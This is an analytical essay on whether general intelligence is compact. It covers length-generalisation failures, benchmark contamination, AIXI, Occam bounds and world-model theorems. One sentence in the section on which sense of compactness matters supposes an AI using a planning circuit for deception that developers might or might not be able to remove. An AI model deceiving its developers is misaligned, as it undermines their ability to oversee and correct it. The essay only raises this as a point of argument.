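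A multiplication network that was nearly perfect on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2, but got it wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits written this way.

The original success was good evidence that the network had a procedure it could repeat along the number, but much weaker evidence that the procedure was addition. A rule that adds column by column but looks back only 20 places for an incoming carry is about as short as the real rule and runs on numbers of any length. By the formula above, it would go wrong on at most about two in a thousand random 2,000-bit sums, so a few hundred random tests could easily miss the difference.

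The failures don't show that the procedure was complicated, because the rule with the 20-place limit is wrong but still compact. But Price and colleagues found that networks with different random starts failed on different zero-padded examples, which suggests that they didn't all share one simple rule.

The random starting point also affected how well networks handled long carries. Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 random starting points and recorded the carry length at which each trained network began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, that length was between 7 and 9 digits. Nearly all the rest reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. The gap suggests that training tends to produce one of two kinds of solution, and that the better kind is rare. They roughly extrapolated that it would take 200 million attempts to find a network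 that could handle a 1,000-digit carry.

A better design made success depend much less on luck. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) trained five networks to multiply, and all five got more than 90% of the output bits right on 2,000-bit numbers. Most still made a few errors on short problems, sometimes even on problems from the training set. Freivalds and Liepins held that a network that had truly inferred the algorithm would make no errors at any length. That standard is stricter than the one we apply to people, who can know how to do long multiplication and still make mistakes. The pattern of errors seems a better guide to whether a network has learned the algorithm than their number, because a tired person's mistakes are scattered, whereas errors that cluster on long carries point to a missing part of the rule.

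### Testing several shifts together

Researchers who train networks to carry out algorithms now often test them on more than longer inputs. Hashemi and colleagues use three tests. The length test uses longer inputs but keeps the numbers within the training range. The value test keeps the length the same and uses larger numbers than any in training. The adversarial test changes each input slightly, within a fixed limit, to cause the largest possible error. They regard success on all three as strong evidence that a network has learned the underlying procedure, since each test can expose a shortcut that the others miss. For instance, a network might handle long lists by comparing neighbours but still make mistakes when the entries are a thousand times larger.

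Even these three tests might have missed the Neural GPU's trouble with carries. A sum with a carry running through 50 places needn't be a slight alteration of an ordinary sum. Price and his colleagues found the problem because they knew how addition works and could pick inputs that exercise its rarest step. For reasoning in general, nobody knows what the equivalent of a long carry would be, so a tester can't deliberately look for it. (No finite set of tests can settle which rule a learner follows in any case, a difficulty associated with the philosopher Nelson Goodman.)

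### When the learner has read the internet

Everyone knew what was in the Neural GPU's training data, but a language model's developers may not know what is in theirs. They usually try to remove test questions from the training text by searching for matching strings of words, which misses reworded versions of the same questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such *semantic duplicates* in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers published that data. One test question, for example, was to write a program that turns a list of lists into a single list. The training data contained a program that did the same job with different variable names and a different method. The researchers searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They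 found semantic duplicates for every question in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of the questions they took from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. When they tried the filters that developers use, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

To see whether training on duplicates of test questions affects accuracy, researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the practised half and the other half. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on unpractised questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on text that was only similar in topic barely helped.

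Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalisation*, because the gains extended to new questions from the same test but mostly not to related tests. The MuSR comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the related test, a set of detective puzzles, might have been too hard to show a real improvement. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, when guessing would score about 24%.

Given these results, we can't assume that a high score on an apparently new test shows competence far from training. But the results don't show that language models lack a general mechanism. A model may have been trained on a problem and still solve it by a method that would have worked if the problem had not been in its training data.

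One way around the problem is to train a model on text that can't contain the answers. Talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters, was trained only on text from before 1931 and then tested on problems in Python, a programming language created decades later. According to *Introducing talkie*, the prompt contained a few Python functions for it to learn from, and it had 100 attempts at each problem. In one success, reported in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie changed an addition to a subtraction to write the decoding half of a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. The change is small, but talkie can't have copied it from a Python manual unless later text slipped into its training data.

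A clean test requires more than keeping Python out of the training data. The old text still contained arithmetic and ciphers, so the model above succeeded with familiar ideas in an unfamiliar notation. To show that a model can learn new rules, a tester would also have to search the training text for the same idea in other forms, count the examples in the prompt as training, and choose some test cases that exercise rarely used parts of the rule. Including related tasks would help show how far any success extends. Spiesberger and colleagues say that a strict separation of this kind, checked against open training data, "has never been tried".

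### Whether humans are general

No one has a list of what our ancestors' brains had to deal with either. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way". They say we call ourselves general because we define generality by the things we can do and can't perceive what we are missing. Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, but they think he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. A programmer can, without great difficulty, write a program that plays far better than he does.

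AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the co-authors, had already made this case on a podcast in 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in public. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but said that brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that a brain which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

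Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, so what a brain could do with unlimited memory is irrelevant. For example, ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules for sorting those sets into two groups. Most of those rules have no pattern, so nobody could learn one except by memorising it case by case.

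Goldfeder and his colleagues are right about universality, because no learner can master most patternless rules, whether it uses one algorithm or a thousand tools. The appeal to Turing machines helps Hassabis no more than it helped Ruthenis. But people still succeed at things that selection never rewarded, and that needs explaining. Goldfeder and his colleagues themselves say that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Hassabis's point about inventing chess is therefore the better one, because it concerns the breadth of human ability, while Carlsen's play only shows how high that ability can reach.

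*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), treats generality as a matter of degree. It defines general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. Every creature has this ability to some extent, but none has it for all goals and environments. Humans, for example, do badly in the deep sea, can't detect electric fields in water and can't hover in place while dodging a ball. Generality also can't be measured on a single scale, because there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.

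Some researchers expect AI to be a *strange intelligence*, superhuman at some things and worse than most people at others, sometimes within the same subject. They argue that a silly mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, nor does a high IQ score show that it has broad abilities. This is a sensible warning about judging how able a system is, but mistakes can still reveal how it works. A system that gets 2 × 2 wrong because of some extra zeros may still be very good at multiplication, but it isn't faithfully carrying out the ordinary method.

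### Measuring generality apart from capability

If generality comes in degrees, it should be possible to measure it, and one proposal does so separately from capability. It begins by giving each task a difficulty *h*, such as the number of steps in a maze. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks at that difficulty which a learner solves. Then compute

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*  and  *M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

Ψ is the area under the learner's success curve, and this is its *capability*. *M*/Ψ is the average difficulty of its successes. If a learner solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, that average is exactly half its capability. The *spread* measures how far a learner departs from this pattern, and *generality* is the inverse of spread:

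*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)  and  generality = 1/*S*

Here are three invented learners, with difficulties running from 0 to 10.

| What the learner solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Every task up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

The learner in the second row might be a specialist that can do anything in half the subjects and nothing in the others. It is as capable as the first learner but much less general. The learner in the third row is perfectly general but not very capable.

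In real data, capability and generality can vary independently. Among 496 people who attempted 23 maze puzzles, capability and a normalised version of generality had a correlation of only 0.03, and about 13% of the people did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. On puzzles about continuing a letter series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some hard series of that type but missed simple series of other types, so they were less general than most of the 48 people who took the same test.

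Which system counts as most general depends on the measure of difficulty. When researchers compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, the most general program under one measure was a type of decision tree, and under another it was a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between groups. The choice of tasks also matters, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's worry about how to weigh one task against another still applies to the metric.

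It also measures only performance, so a program with a thousand separate tricks could score the same as one with a single method.

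## What it means for a mechanism to be compact

To tell whether a learner uses one method or many separate tricks, we first need to decide what would count as one method if we could look inside it. People who call intelligence "simple" or "compact" mean at least four different things, and a system can be compact in one sense but not in another.

### Four senses of "compact"

A mechanism may have a *short description*. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, defines as the length of the shortest program that produces a given output *x*:

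K(*x*) = min { |*q*| : U(*q*) = *x* }

Here U is a universal machine, which can run any program, and |*q*| is the length of program *q* in bits. A string of a million ones has a low K because "print 1 a million times" produces it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

The length depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in "play chess" instruction would make chess look trivial. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. An interpreter can be very small. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a minimal language that John Tromp invented in 2004 to make K concrete, and Justine (2022) gives the size of an interpreter for that language, written in the language itself, as 232 bits. An interpreter for the chess language would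 be much longer because it would have to contain the chess player. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, warn that the choice of machine may still matter in practice, so a fair test would use a minimal language chosen beforehand.

A short program that goes through the same steps as a mechanism shows that the mechanism has a short description. Giving the same answers isn't enough, since one line of code can calculate every entry in a printed multiplication table without looking it up. It is much harder to show that a mechanism has no short description, because no program can compute K, the length of the shortest description, for every input. A failure to find a short description may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

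"Compact" can also mean *non-composite*, as it mostly does in a 2022 LessWrong post, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* The AI researcher Marvin Minsky held the opposite view, that intelligence comes from a large society of simple but very different processes. LibreTexts' *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* quotes him: "The trick is that there is no trick." Every mechanism has parts, so a mechanism counts as composite only if it can be divided into narrow ones, each of which handles one kind of task and contributes nothing to the others.

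In a third sense, a mechanism is compact if it is *reused* for most of the processing in many unlike tasks. *Duplications and domain-generality* (Endress, 2019) illustrates this with a company that has a piano factory and a motorcycle factory, both of which need cleaning. Head office might send the same cleaners to both, or each factory might employ its own. The floors end up equally clean either way, but only the first arrangement reuses cleaners. If a brain or a network reuses one mechanism, then damaging it should harm performance on all the tasks, improving it should help with all of them, and two tasks that need it at the same moment should interfere with each other.

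Finally, there may be a *short learning rule* that acquires a vast amount of content. The human genome contains 6 billion bits, far fewer than the number needed to describe each connection in a brain with ten numbers, which LibreTexts puts at about 70 quadrillion in a rough estimate.

To test for a short learning rule, one would count the bits in the learner before it has any experience, then give the same rule very different things to learn. A team led by Mriganka Sur did something like the second step in newborn ferrets by rerouting signals from their eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That hearing area developed a disorderly version of the visual area's usual map, and the ferrets learned to respond differently to lights from different directions. The vision tests were crude, so this is only limited evidence for a common rule.

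### The compact and ensemble hypotheses

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, which its author calls "exploratory and unconfident", sets out two hypotheses. Under the *compact hypothesis*, some non-composite algorithms work efficiently across the domains we meet in the real world, and general intelligence consists of running one. Under the *ensemble hypothesis*, no non-composite algorithm works across those domains, or any that does is hopelessly inefficient, so a generally intelligent system has to select, generate and combine many narrow problem-solvers. Some of these solvers may serve several domains, and a single domain may need more than one.

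The two hypotheses differ most over what happens when a system improves at one task. If the compact hypothesis is right, a system that gets better at predicting the weather should also get better at predicting share prices and other people's behaviour, because the same algorithm does all three. If the ensemble hypothesis is right, the system generally has to learn to predict share prices separately. The author infers that in an ensemble world AI would advance much more slowly, and superhuman prediction in every domain would be infeasible. A commenter asked why an AI that can run in parallel couldn't learn all the domains. If it could, an ensemble could be as broad as any other system.

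Another commenter objected that there are three kinds of agent. One applies the same process to every task. Another has a fixed set of special-purpose processes and can do little beyond them. The third, in between, needs a special-purpose process for each kind of task but can make new ones as it goes. A comment under an earlier post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, calls much the same thing a "skill acquisition module", which isn't intelligent by itself but produces modules that are good at particular things.

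This middle case complicates the predictions about transfer. Suppose an agent practises chess, and we then measure both how well it plays Go immediately and how much practice it needs to become good at Go. An agent that makes new skills might start no better at Go but learn it faster, if the chess practice improved how it makes skills. An agent with one process for everything might not improve on either measure, because much of what anyone learns from chess is about chess positions. The post's author replied that faster learning is different from better performance across all existing domains. That seems right, so an experiment that measures only the immediate Go score would miss the kind of transfer that the middle case predicts.

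The author also said that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly meant to describe this middle case. But an agent that makes its own skills could do so with a very short rule. It would then fit the post's definition of an ensemble while also being a compact learner, if "compact" means having a short learning rule.

The post also suggests that general intelligence is more likely to be compact if the world has more exploitable structure. The commenter who proposed the middle case doubted this and imagined two landscapes in which the task is to find high ground. One is a broad hill covered in random bumps, and the other is a flat plain with a hundred tall, thin spikes. Knowing the second landscape helps far more, but each spike has to be found separately. A world with a lot of structure could therefore still reward a collection of narrow skills.

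### AIXI

AIXI is an imaginary agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as a mathematical ideal of intelligence. In each cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ, then receives an observation *o*ₖ and a numerical reward *r*ₖ, until its life ends at cycle *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the entire agent into one line:

*a*ₖ = arg max_{*a*ₖ} Σ_{*o*ₖ*r*ₖ} … max_{*a*ₘ} Σ_{*o*ₘ*r*ₘ} [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ_*q* 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

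The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum covers every program *q* that, given the agent's actions, would have produced exactly these observations and rewards. These programs are AIXI's hypotheses about the world. Each extra bit in a program's length ℓ(*q*) halves its weight, so a 20-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. A program drops out when its output conflicts with what has happened. The square brackets contain the total future reward. The alternating sums and maxima then average over what the world might do and pick the best action at each later step.

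Hutter argues that AIXI could learn any learnable task starting with essentially no knowledge of our world, but nobody can run it. Some programs go on forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify them all, so nobody can calculate the last sum exactly. The best available procedure gives a series of estimates that eventually settle on the right answer, without any signal that they have done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that even finding a nearly optimal policy is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can always do it in finite time.

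The calculation would be hopeless even without that problem. There are about 10³⁰ programs of exactly 100 bits. An agent with ten actions and ten observations at each step has 10⁴⁰ possible futures to consider if it looks only 20 steps ahead.

Researchers have built cut-down versions of AIXI, including one Hutter describes that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. By 2026, though, Genewein and colleagues still described the search for practical algorithms that scale as elusive. They also suggest that pretraining a large model can be viewed as a resource-limited approximation to AIXI's way of predicting. If so, the approximation that works has billions of weights, and we can infer very little about its size from AIXI's one-line definition.

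Legg proved that no predictor can be short, universal and possible to run all at once. For any program *p* that predicts the next bit of a sequence, another program can generate a sequence by running *p* at every step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. *p* gets every bit of that sequence wrong, although the program that generates it is barely longer than *p*. So a predictor that can eventually learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*.

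This rules out a short program that learns everything, but is weaker evidence against a short program that learns most of what matters here, because real-world data isn't usually constructed to contradict one particular predictor. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that becomes all zeros after some point, however complicated its beginning.

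AIXI is harder to classify as composite or not. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* says that AIXI isn't compact, even though its description may be short. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the best policy in a mixture of environments, each with its own weight, and one could count the environments as AIXI's parts. But nobody has to supply them separately, since one rule lists and weights them all. I consider this case undecided.

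### Interpreters, tables and toolboxes

A program interpreter is short, and it can run a chess program, a tax program or any other program. Justine's example is only 232 bits. Every task passes through the interpreter, and it isn't a collection of narrow parts, but it contains no knowledge of chess or tax and can't learn any. If you translate the chess program for a different interpreter, the system plays as well as before, but if you delete the program, it can't play at all. Since the program does the work, the definition of reuse has to specify *most of the work*, or any computer would contain a compact general algorithm.

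A lookup table fails for a similar reason. The same few lines of code can find any entry, but the table has to store every answer. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, compare the search for special-case tricks to writing a phone book, because no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan directory will produce the numbers in the second half.

A short learning rule is interesting only if it also makes new tasks quicker to learn. Suppose the table adds an entry whenever somebody supplies a correct answer. Its learning rule is then one line long, and it can acquire as much content as its memory holds, but it never gets better at questions it hasn't seen.

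A toolbox can have a very short composer too. One commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points to the weighted majority algorithm, which combines the predictions of many experts, each of which may be a program. In a basic version for yes-or-no questions, every expert starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm goes with the side that has more total weight, then halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most three-quarters of what it was. Suppose there are 1,000 experts and one of them is always right. That expert's weight stays at 1, so after *M* mistakes

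1 ≤ 1,000 × (3/4)^*M*

which means that *M* can't exceed 24, however many questions there are.

That is impressive for a few lines of code, but the algorithm needs at least one good expert. If all 1,000 experts guessed at random, it would do no better than guessing. Another commenter objected that the hard part is combining experts in *different* areas, such as a program for social conversation and one that predicts the stock market. Voting doesn't help there, because the experts answer different questions.

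One could test whether a composer or its tools matter more by giving the composer new tools, giving the old tools a cruder composer, and comparing the losses in performance. In Hanson's toolbox account, the tools matter more. If changing the composer caused nearly all the loss across many unlike tasks, we would have found something close to a compact general algorithm.

### Many copies of one circuit

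Babies can detect repetition by seven months. After hearing strings of syllables such as "ledidi" and "wijeje", in which the last two syllables match, they responded differently to new strings that kept this pattern, such as "bapopo", than to ones that didn't, such as "babapo". People can also detect repetition in musical tones and pictures, and bees can detect it in colours and smells. One general mechanism for detecting sameness seems like an obvious explanation.

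Endress doubts it because the ability has odd gaps. Adults who listened to made-up words learned a repetition pattern in the vowels but not in the consonants, whereas rats learned both equally well. Adults also failed to learn patterns such as noun-noun-verb, even after they had practised sorting nouns from verbs and been told to look for a pattern of nouns and verbs, but they could learn the same kind of pattern with animals and clothes. Endress suggests that the brain has many separate detectors, which evolution may have made by copying, and that some kinds of information don't have one. He calls such mechanisms *domain-bound*.

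He also proposes a simple circuit for this. Inhibitory neurons normally block incoming signals, but a repeated item suppresses the inhibition, so its signal gets through. As of 2019, this model had no direct experimental support.

The gaps don't establish separate copies, because a single detector with no connection to nouns and verbs would leave the same gap. Endress grants this in a footnote, where he says that head office might send one team of cleaners to only some of the factories. His other predictions are better tests. If there are separate copies, they should be able to work at the same time, and a person who is good at detecting repetition in one domain needn't be good at it in another.

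If Endress is right, this part of the brain is compact in one sense but not in others. Suppose one detector takes 1,000 bits to describe and there are 100 of them. Describing each separately would take 100,000 bits, but describing the circuit once and adding 20 bits for each copy's location takes only 3,000. The description is short, but the mechanism is composite, and its parts share only a design. Salamon and colleagues would count such copying as evidence of simplicity, since they say that if intelligence has simple principles, evolution might increase it by adding more copies of existing brain structures. The same brain would be an ensemble under the definition in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*.

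### Which sense the argument needs

The table applies the four senses to all five cases, and counts a mechanism as reused only if it does most of the work.

| Case | Short description | Non-composite | Reused | Short learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes, but nobody can run it | Undecided | Yes | Yes, but nobody can run it |
| Program interpreter | Yes | Yes | No, the programs do the work | No, it doesn't learn |
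| Lookup table | Only if the entries follow a pattern | No | No, the entries do the work | Yes, if it records new answers |
| Large toolbox, short composer | Usually not | No | Only if the composer does most of the work | Only if a short rule makes the tools |
| Copies of one circuit | Yes | No | No, only the design is shared | The copying doesn't settle it |

The argument from broad competence depends most on reuse, because its fourth step is that one mechanism serves many unlike tasks. A short description doesn't establish reuse, since a hundred copies of a circuit also have a short description. If an AI used separate copies of a planning circuit for engineering and for deception, its developers could in principle remove one and keep the other. Ruthenis's claim that they can't separate these skills therefore requires the AI to use the same circuit for both.

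The mechanism can have many parts, even fifty, provided that all of them take part in most tasks. It must also be short enough to count as compact, and it must be able to run on the brain or computer that supposedly contains it, which AIXI can't.

A short learning rule is the easiest of the four to establish. Engineers can count the lines in their own training code, and the size of the genome limits how long the rule can be in humans. But it is also the least informative. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had learned a mass of shallow patterns, even though its training procedure was simple.

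The argument is strongest when the reused mechanism is the learning rule itself, so that the same short rule explains most of how a person or a machine masters anything new. Showing this would require separating the rule's contribution from that of the learner's existing knowledge. An adult who learns to drive in thirty hours has also spent decades judging distances, following rules and guessing what other people will do next, so the thirty hours alone don't show how much of the learning is due to the learning rule.

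## What can be proved about a learner from its performance

Mathematicians have proved a good deal about how well a learner will perform if its rule is simple. The argument from broad competence depends on inferring a simple rule from good performance, and mathematicians have proved much less about that.

### Green and grue

In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a riddle about emeralds. An object is *grue* if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same evidence supports two rules that predict different colors in 2031. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that anyone who learns by induction has to separate predicates that carry over to new cases from predicates that don't.

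In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) restate the riddle for a neural network. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. It may have learned to output "cat" for cats, or to output "cat" for cats when the pixel is red and for dogs when it isn't. Both rules fit every training photograph, but they give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow. A network can represent the second rule almost as easily as the first.

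Nobody expects a real network to make this mistake, but the reason isn't in the training data. Goodman argued that we can't explain it just by calling "green" simpler than "grue", because which is simpler depends on your vocabulary. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, green afterwards) would find "green" contrived, since they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards. So success outside training always depends partly on which rules the learner favours, and a learner with no preferences could continue in any way.

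### Why a short rule that fits is probably right

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. In the 1980s Anselm Blumer and colleagues turned it into a theorem, the simplest version of which can be proved with little more than counting.

Choose a language for writing down rules before looking at any data. With *b* bits you can write at most 2^*b* different rules. Take one that gives the wrong answer in more than a share ε of situations. The chance that it nevertheless gets *m* independent examples right is at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−ε*m*). The chance that *any* of the bad rules survives all *m* examples is therefore at most 2^*b* · e^(−ε*m*). If you want that chance to be no more than δ, you need

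*m* ≥ (*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of ordinary text, and set ε and δ to 0.01. The formula then gives a requirement of about 70,000 examples. With that many, there is at least a 99% chance that every 1,000-bit rule that fits them all is right at least 99% of the time. Lowering δ to one in a million adds only about 900 examples, whereas doubling the rule's length instead raises the requirement to about 139,000.

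The proof depends on the number of rules, not on how simple each one is. If someone listed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ extremely long rules in advance and gave each a 1,000-bit label, the same guarantee would hold. It also holds for rules that are short in the grue language.

The guarantee also covers only situations from the same distribution as the examples. If the examples are 70,000 emeralds examined before 2030, it covers only other emeralds examined before 2030, and the grue rule is right about all of those.

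The bound looks even worse for large networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to write down, so the formula requires more than a trillion independent examples. Networks often do well after training on far fewer examples per weight. Something other than a limited number of possible networks must therefore prevent them from learning the bad rules, and the leading candidate is a preference for simple rules.

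### When a rule survives a change of distribution

Aaronson and colleagues extended the bound to some cases where the test differs from training. They assume that each situation comes as a list of *n* features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the answers on a census form, and that the true rule depends on at most *k* of them. The learner also picks a rule that uses at most *k* features and fits all its examples. With high probability, the learned rule then has an error of at most ε once the number of examples reaches

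*m* ≥ *C* · (*d* + *k* log *n*) / ε · log(1/(δε))

*C* is a fixed constant. Once you know which features the rules use, *d* measures how flexible the rules are by the largest number of examples that they can label in every possible way. The error limit holds in training and in any test where the features that either rule uses keep their joint distribution, however much everything else changes.

The *k* log *n* term arises because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter. There are at most *n*^*k* ways to pick *k* features out of *n*, so specifying the right ones takes about *k* log₂ *n* bits. Picking 5 out of a million takes about 100 bits, and picking 5 out of two million takes about 105. A learner can therefore handle a vast number of irrelevant features, as long as it ends up using few features.

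The proof of the new part is short. Whether the two rules disagree about a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in the test as in training, the rules disagree exactly as often in both, and the older bound already covers the training rate.

The condition needs to cover the features the *learned* rule uses. Suppose the true answer is *x*₁, which is 0 or 1, and a second feature *x*₂ was 0 throughout training. The rule "output 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ" fits all the training data. If *x*₂ is 1 throughout the test, that rule is always wrong, even though nothing about *x*₁ has changed. The red pixel example shows the same problem. Even someone who knows the true rule can't say which changes are safe without knowing something about the learned rule.

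A limit of one feature would have excluded the bad rule. It would also exclude grue, which depends on both the date and whether the stone is an emerald. Goodman could fairly object that this depends on who chose the features. Aaronson and colleagues assume that experience arrives already divided up, for example into sights and sounds. They also prove a version for rules that depend on a few weighted sums of features, because the first layer of a network mixes its inputs. This version depends less on how the data is written down, but the pixel problem returns, because the bad rule from the previous paragraph, "say 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is exactly 1", depends on a single sum.

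Of the kinds of shift described earlier, the theorem covers changes in irrelevant detail. A new combination of familiar features changes their joint distribution, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the combination never appeared in training. If it appeared a tenth as often as in the test, the learner needs roughly ten times as many examples. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an addition network will handle long carries, and rockets are even further outside its scope.

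The same paper includes a small experiment with data from real people. The task was to predict from 2024 census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Training and validation used data from 81,451 Californians, and the test used data from 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty pushed the weights of less useful columns to zero.

| Columns used, on average | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
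|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The extra 600 columns made almost no difference among Californians, but in Texas they worsened performance so much that a rule using eight columns beat the one using 702. Aaronson and colleagues present this only as an association because they couldn't check that the relevant features kept their joint distribution.

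### From success back to shortness

Neither theorem works in reverse. A lookup table can be right about everything it covers without containing a short rule.

Behaviour can't put an upper limit on the length of the mechanism that produces it, because every program has longer equivalents. For example, a program that outputs a number could add 1 to its answer and then subtract 1, as many times as you like, without behaving any differently. A long program can also use every part for some inputs, with no padding. A calculator could add correctly using a hundred separate routines, one for each pair of final digits, and nobody could tell from its answers alone.

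A rule that depends on few features isn't necessarily short either. With 20 yes-or-no features, it may need a table with about a million entries.

A learner's behaviour can set a lower limit on its description length. As Lillicrap and Kording argued, a description of a broad learner has to cover all its abilities, so broad competence by itself raises the minimum length. An upper limit has to come from elsewhere, usually from the size of the learner. The Neural GPU, for example, had too few parameters to store a table of long sums.

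### What a competent agent must encode

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees its current state and chooses an action, and the next state occurs with a fixed probability. Given the same goal and history, it always chooses the same action. Each goal is a sequence, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

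Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Somebody who can only set the agent goals and watch what it does can then work out *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an even chance and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 when *n* is 51 and about 0.01 when *n* is 5,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, suppose a robot will push a sticky door ten times, and the door opens on 30% of pushes. The robot succeeds if it steps left first and the door then opens at most *r* times, or if it steps right first and the door then opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 2, stepping left wins only 38% of the time, so a good robot steps right. When *r* is 3, stepping left wins 65% of the time, so it steps left. An observer who sees the robot switch at 3 out of 10 can conclude that the door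 opens about 30% of the time. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on δ. More pushes make the estimate more precise, and the same method works for every action in every state.

Richens and colleagues also tried this on trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

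The result holds only for goals with more than one step. An agent with only immediate goals can act perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose partly at random, provided it succeeds more than half as often as the best agent, and it needn't see the true state. For agents that don't randomise, simpler bets are enough, such as one between an outcome happening *r* times in a row and failing to happen *s* times in a row.

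Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states applies even to an agent that can't tell any two states apart, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal and know nothing about the world behind its observations. The proof also has no time limit, and after the first choice the agent can do as well as any other by wandering at random. Cifuentes thinks a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

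None of this shows that the world model is compact. Suppose Alice, who learned routes one at a time, had memorised the quickest way between every pair of places in town, including what to do when any given street was closed. Someone could draw an accurate map by asking her enough questions, even though she had no map herself. The theorem holds for any agent that meets its conditions, including one that looks up each action in an enormous table. As Richens and colleagues say, it shows that the agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

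Even a genuine world model may be long. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and one with 1,000 states and 100 actions has 100 million. The world model can be short if a few physical laws generate all these probabilities, but if they follow no pattern, every competent agent has to store them all. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how much an agent must know than of how compactly it could represent that knowledge.

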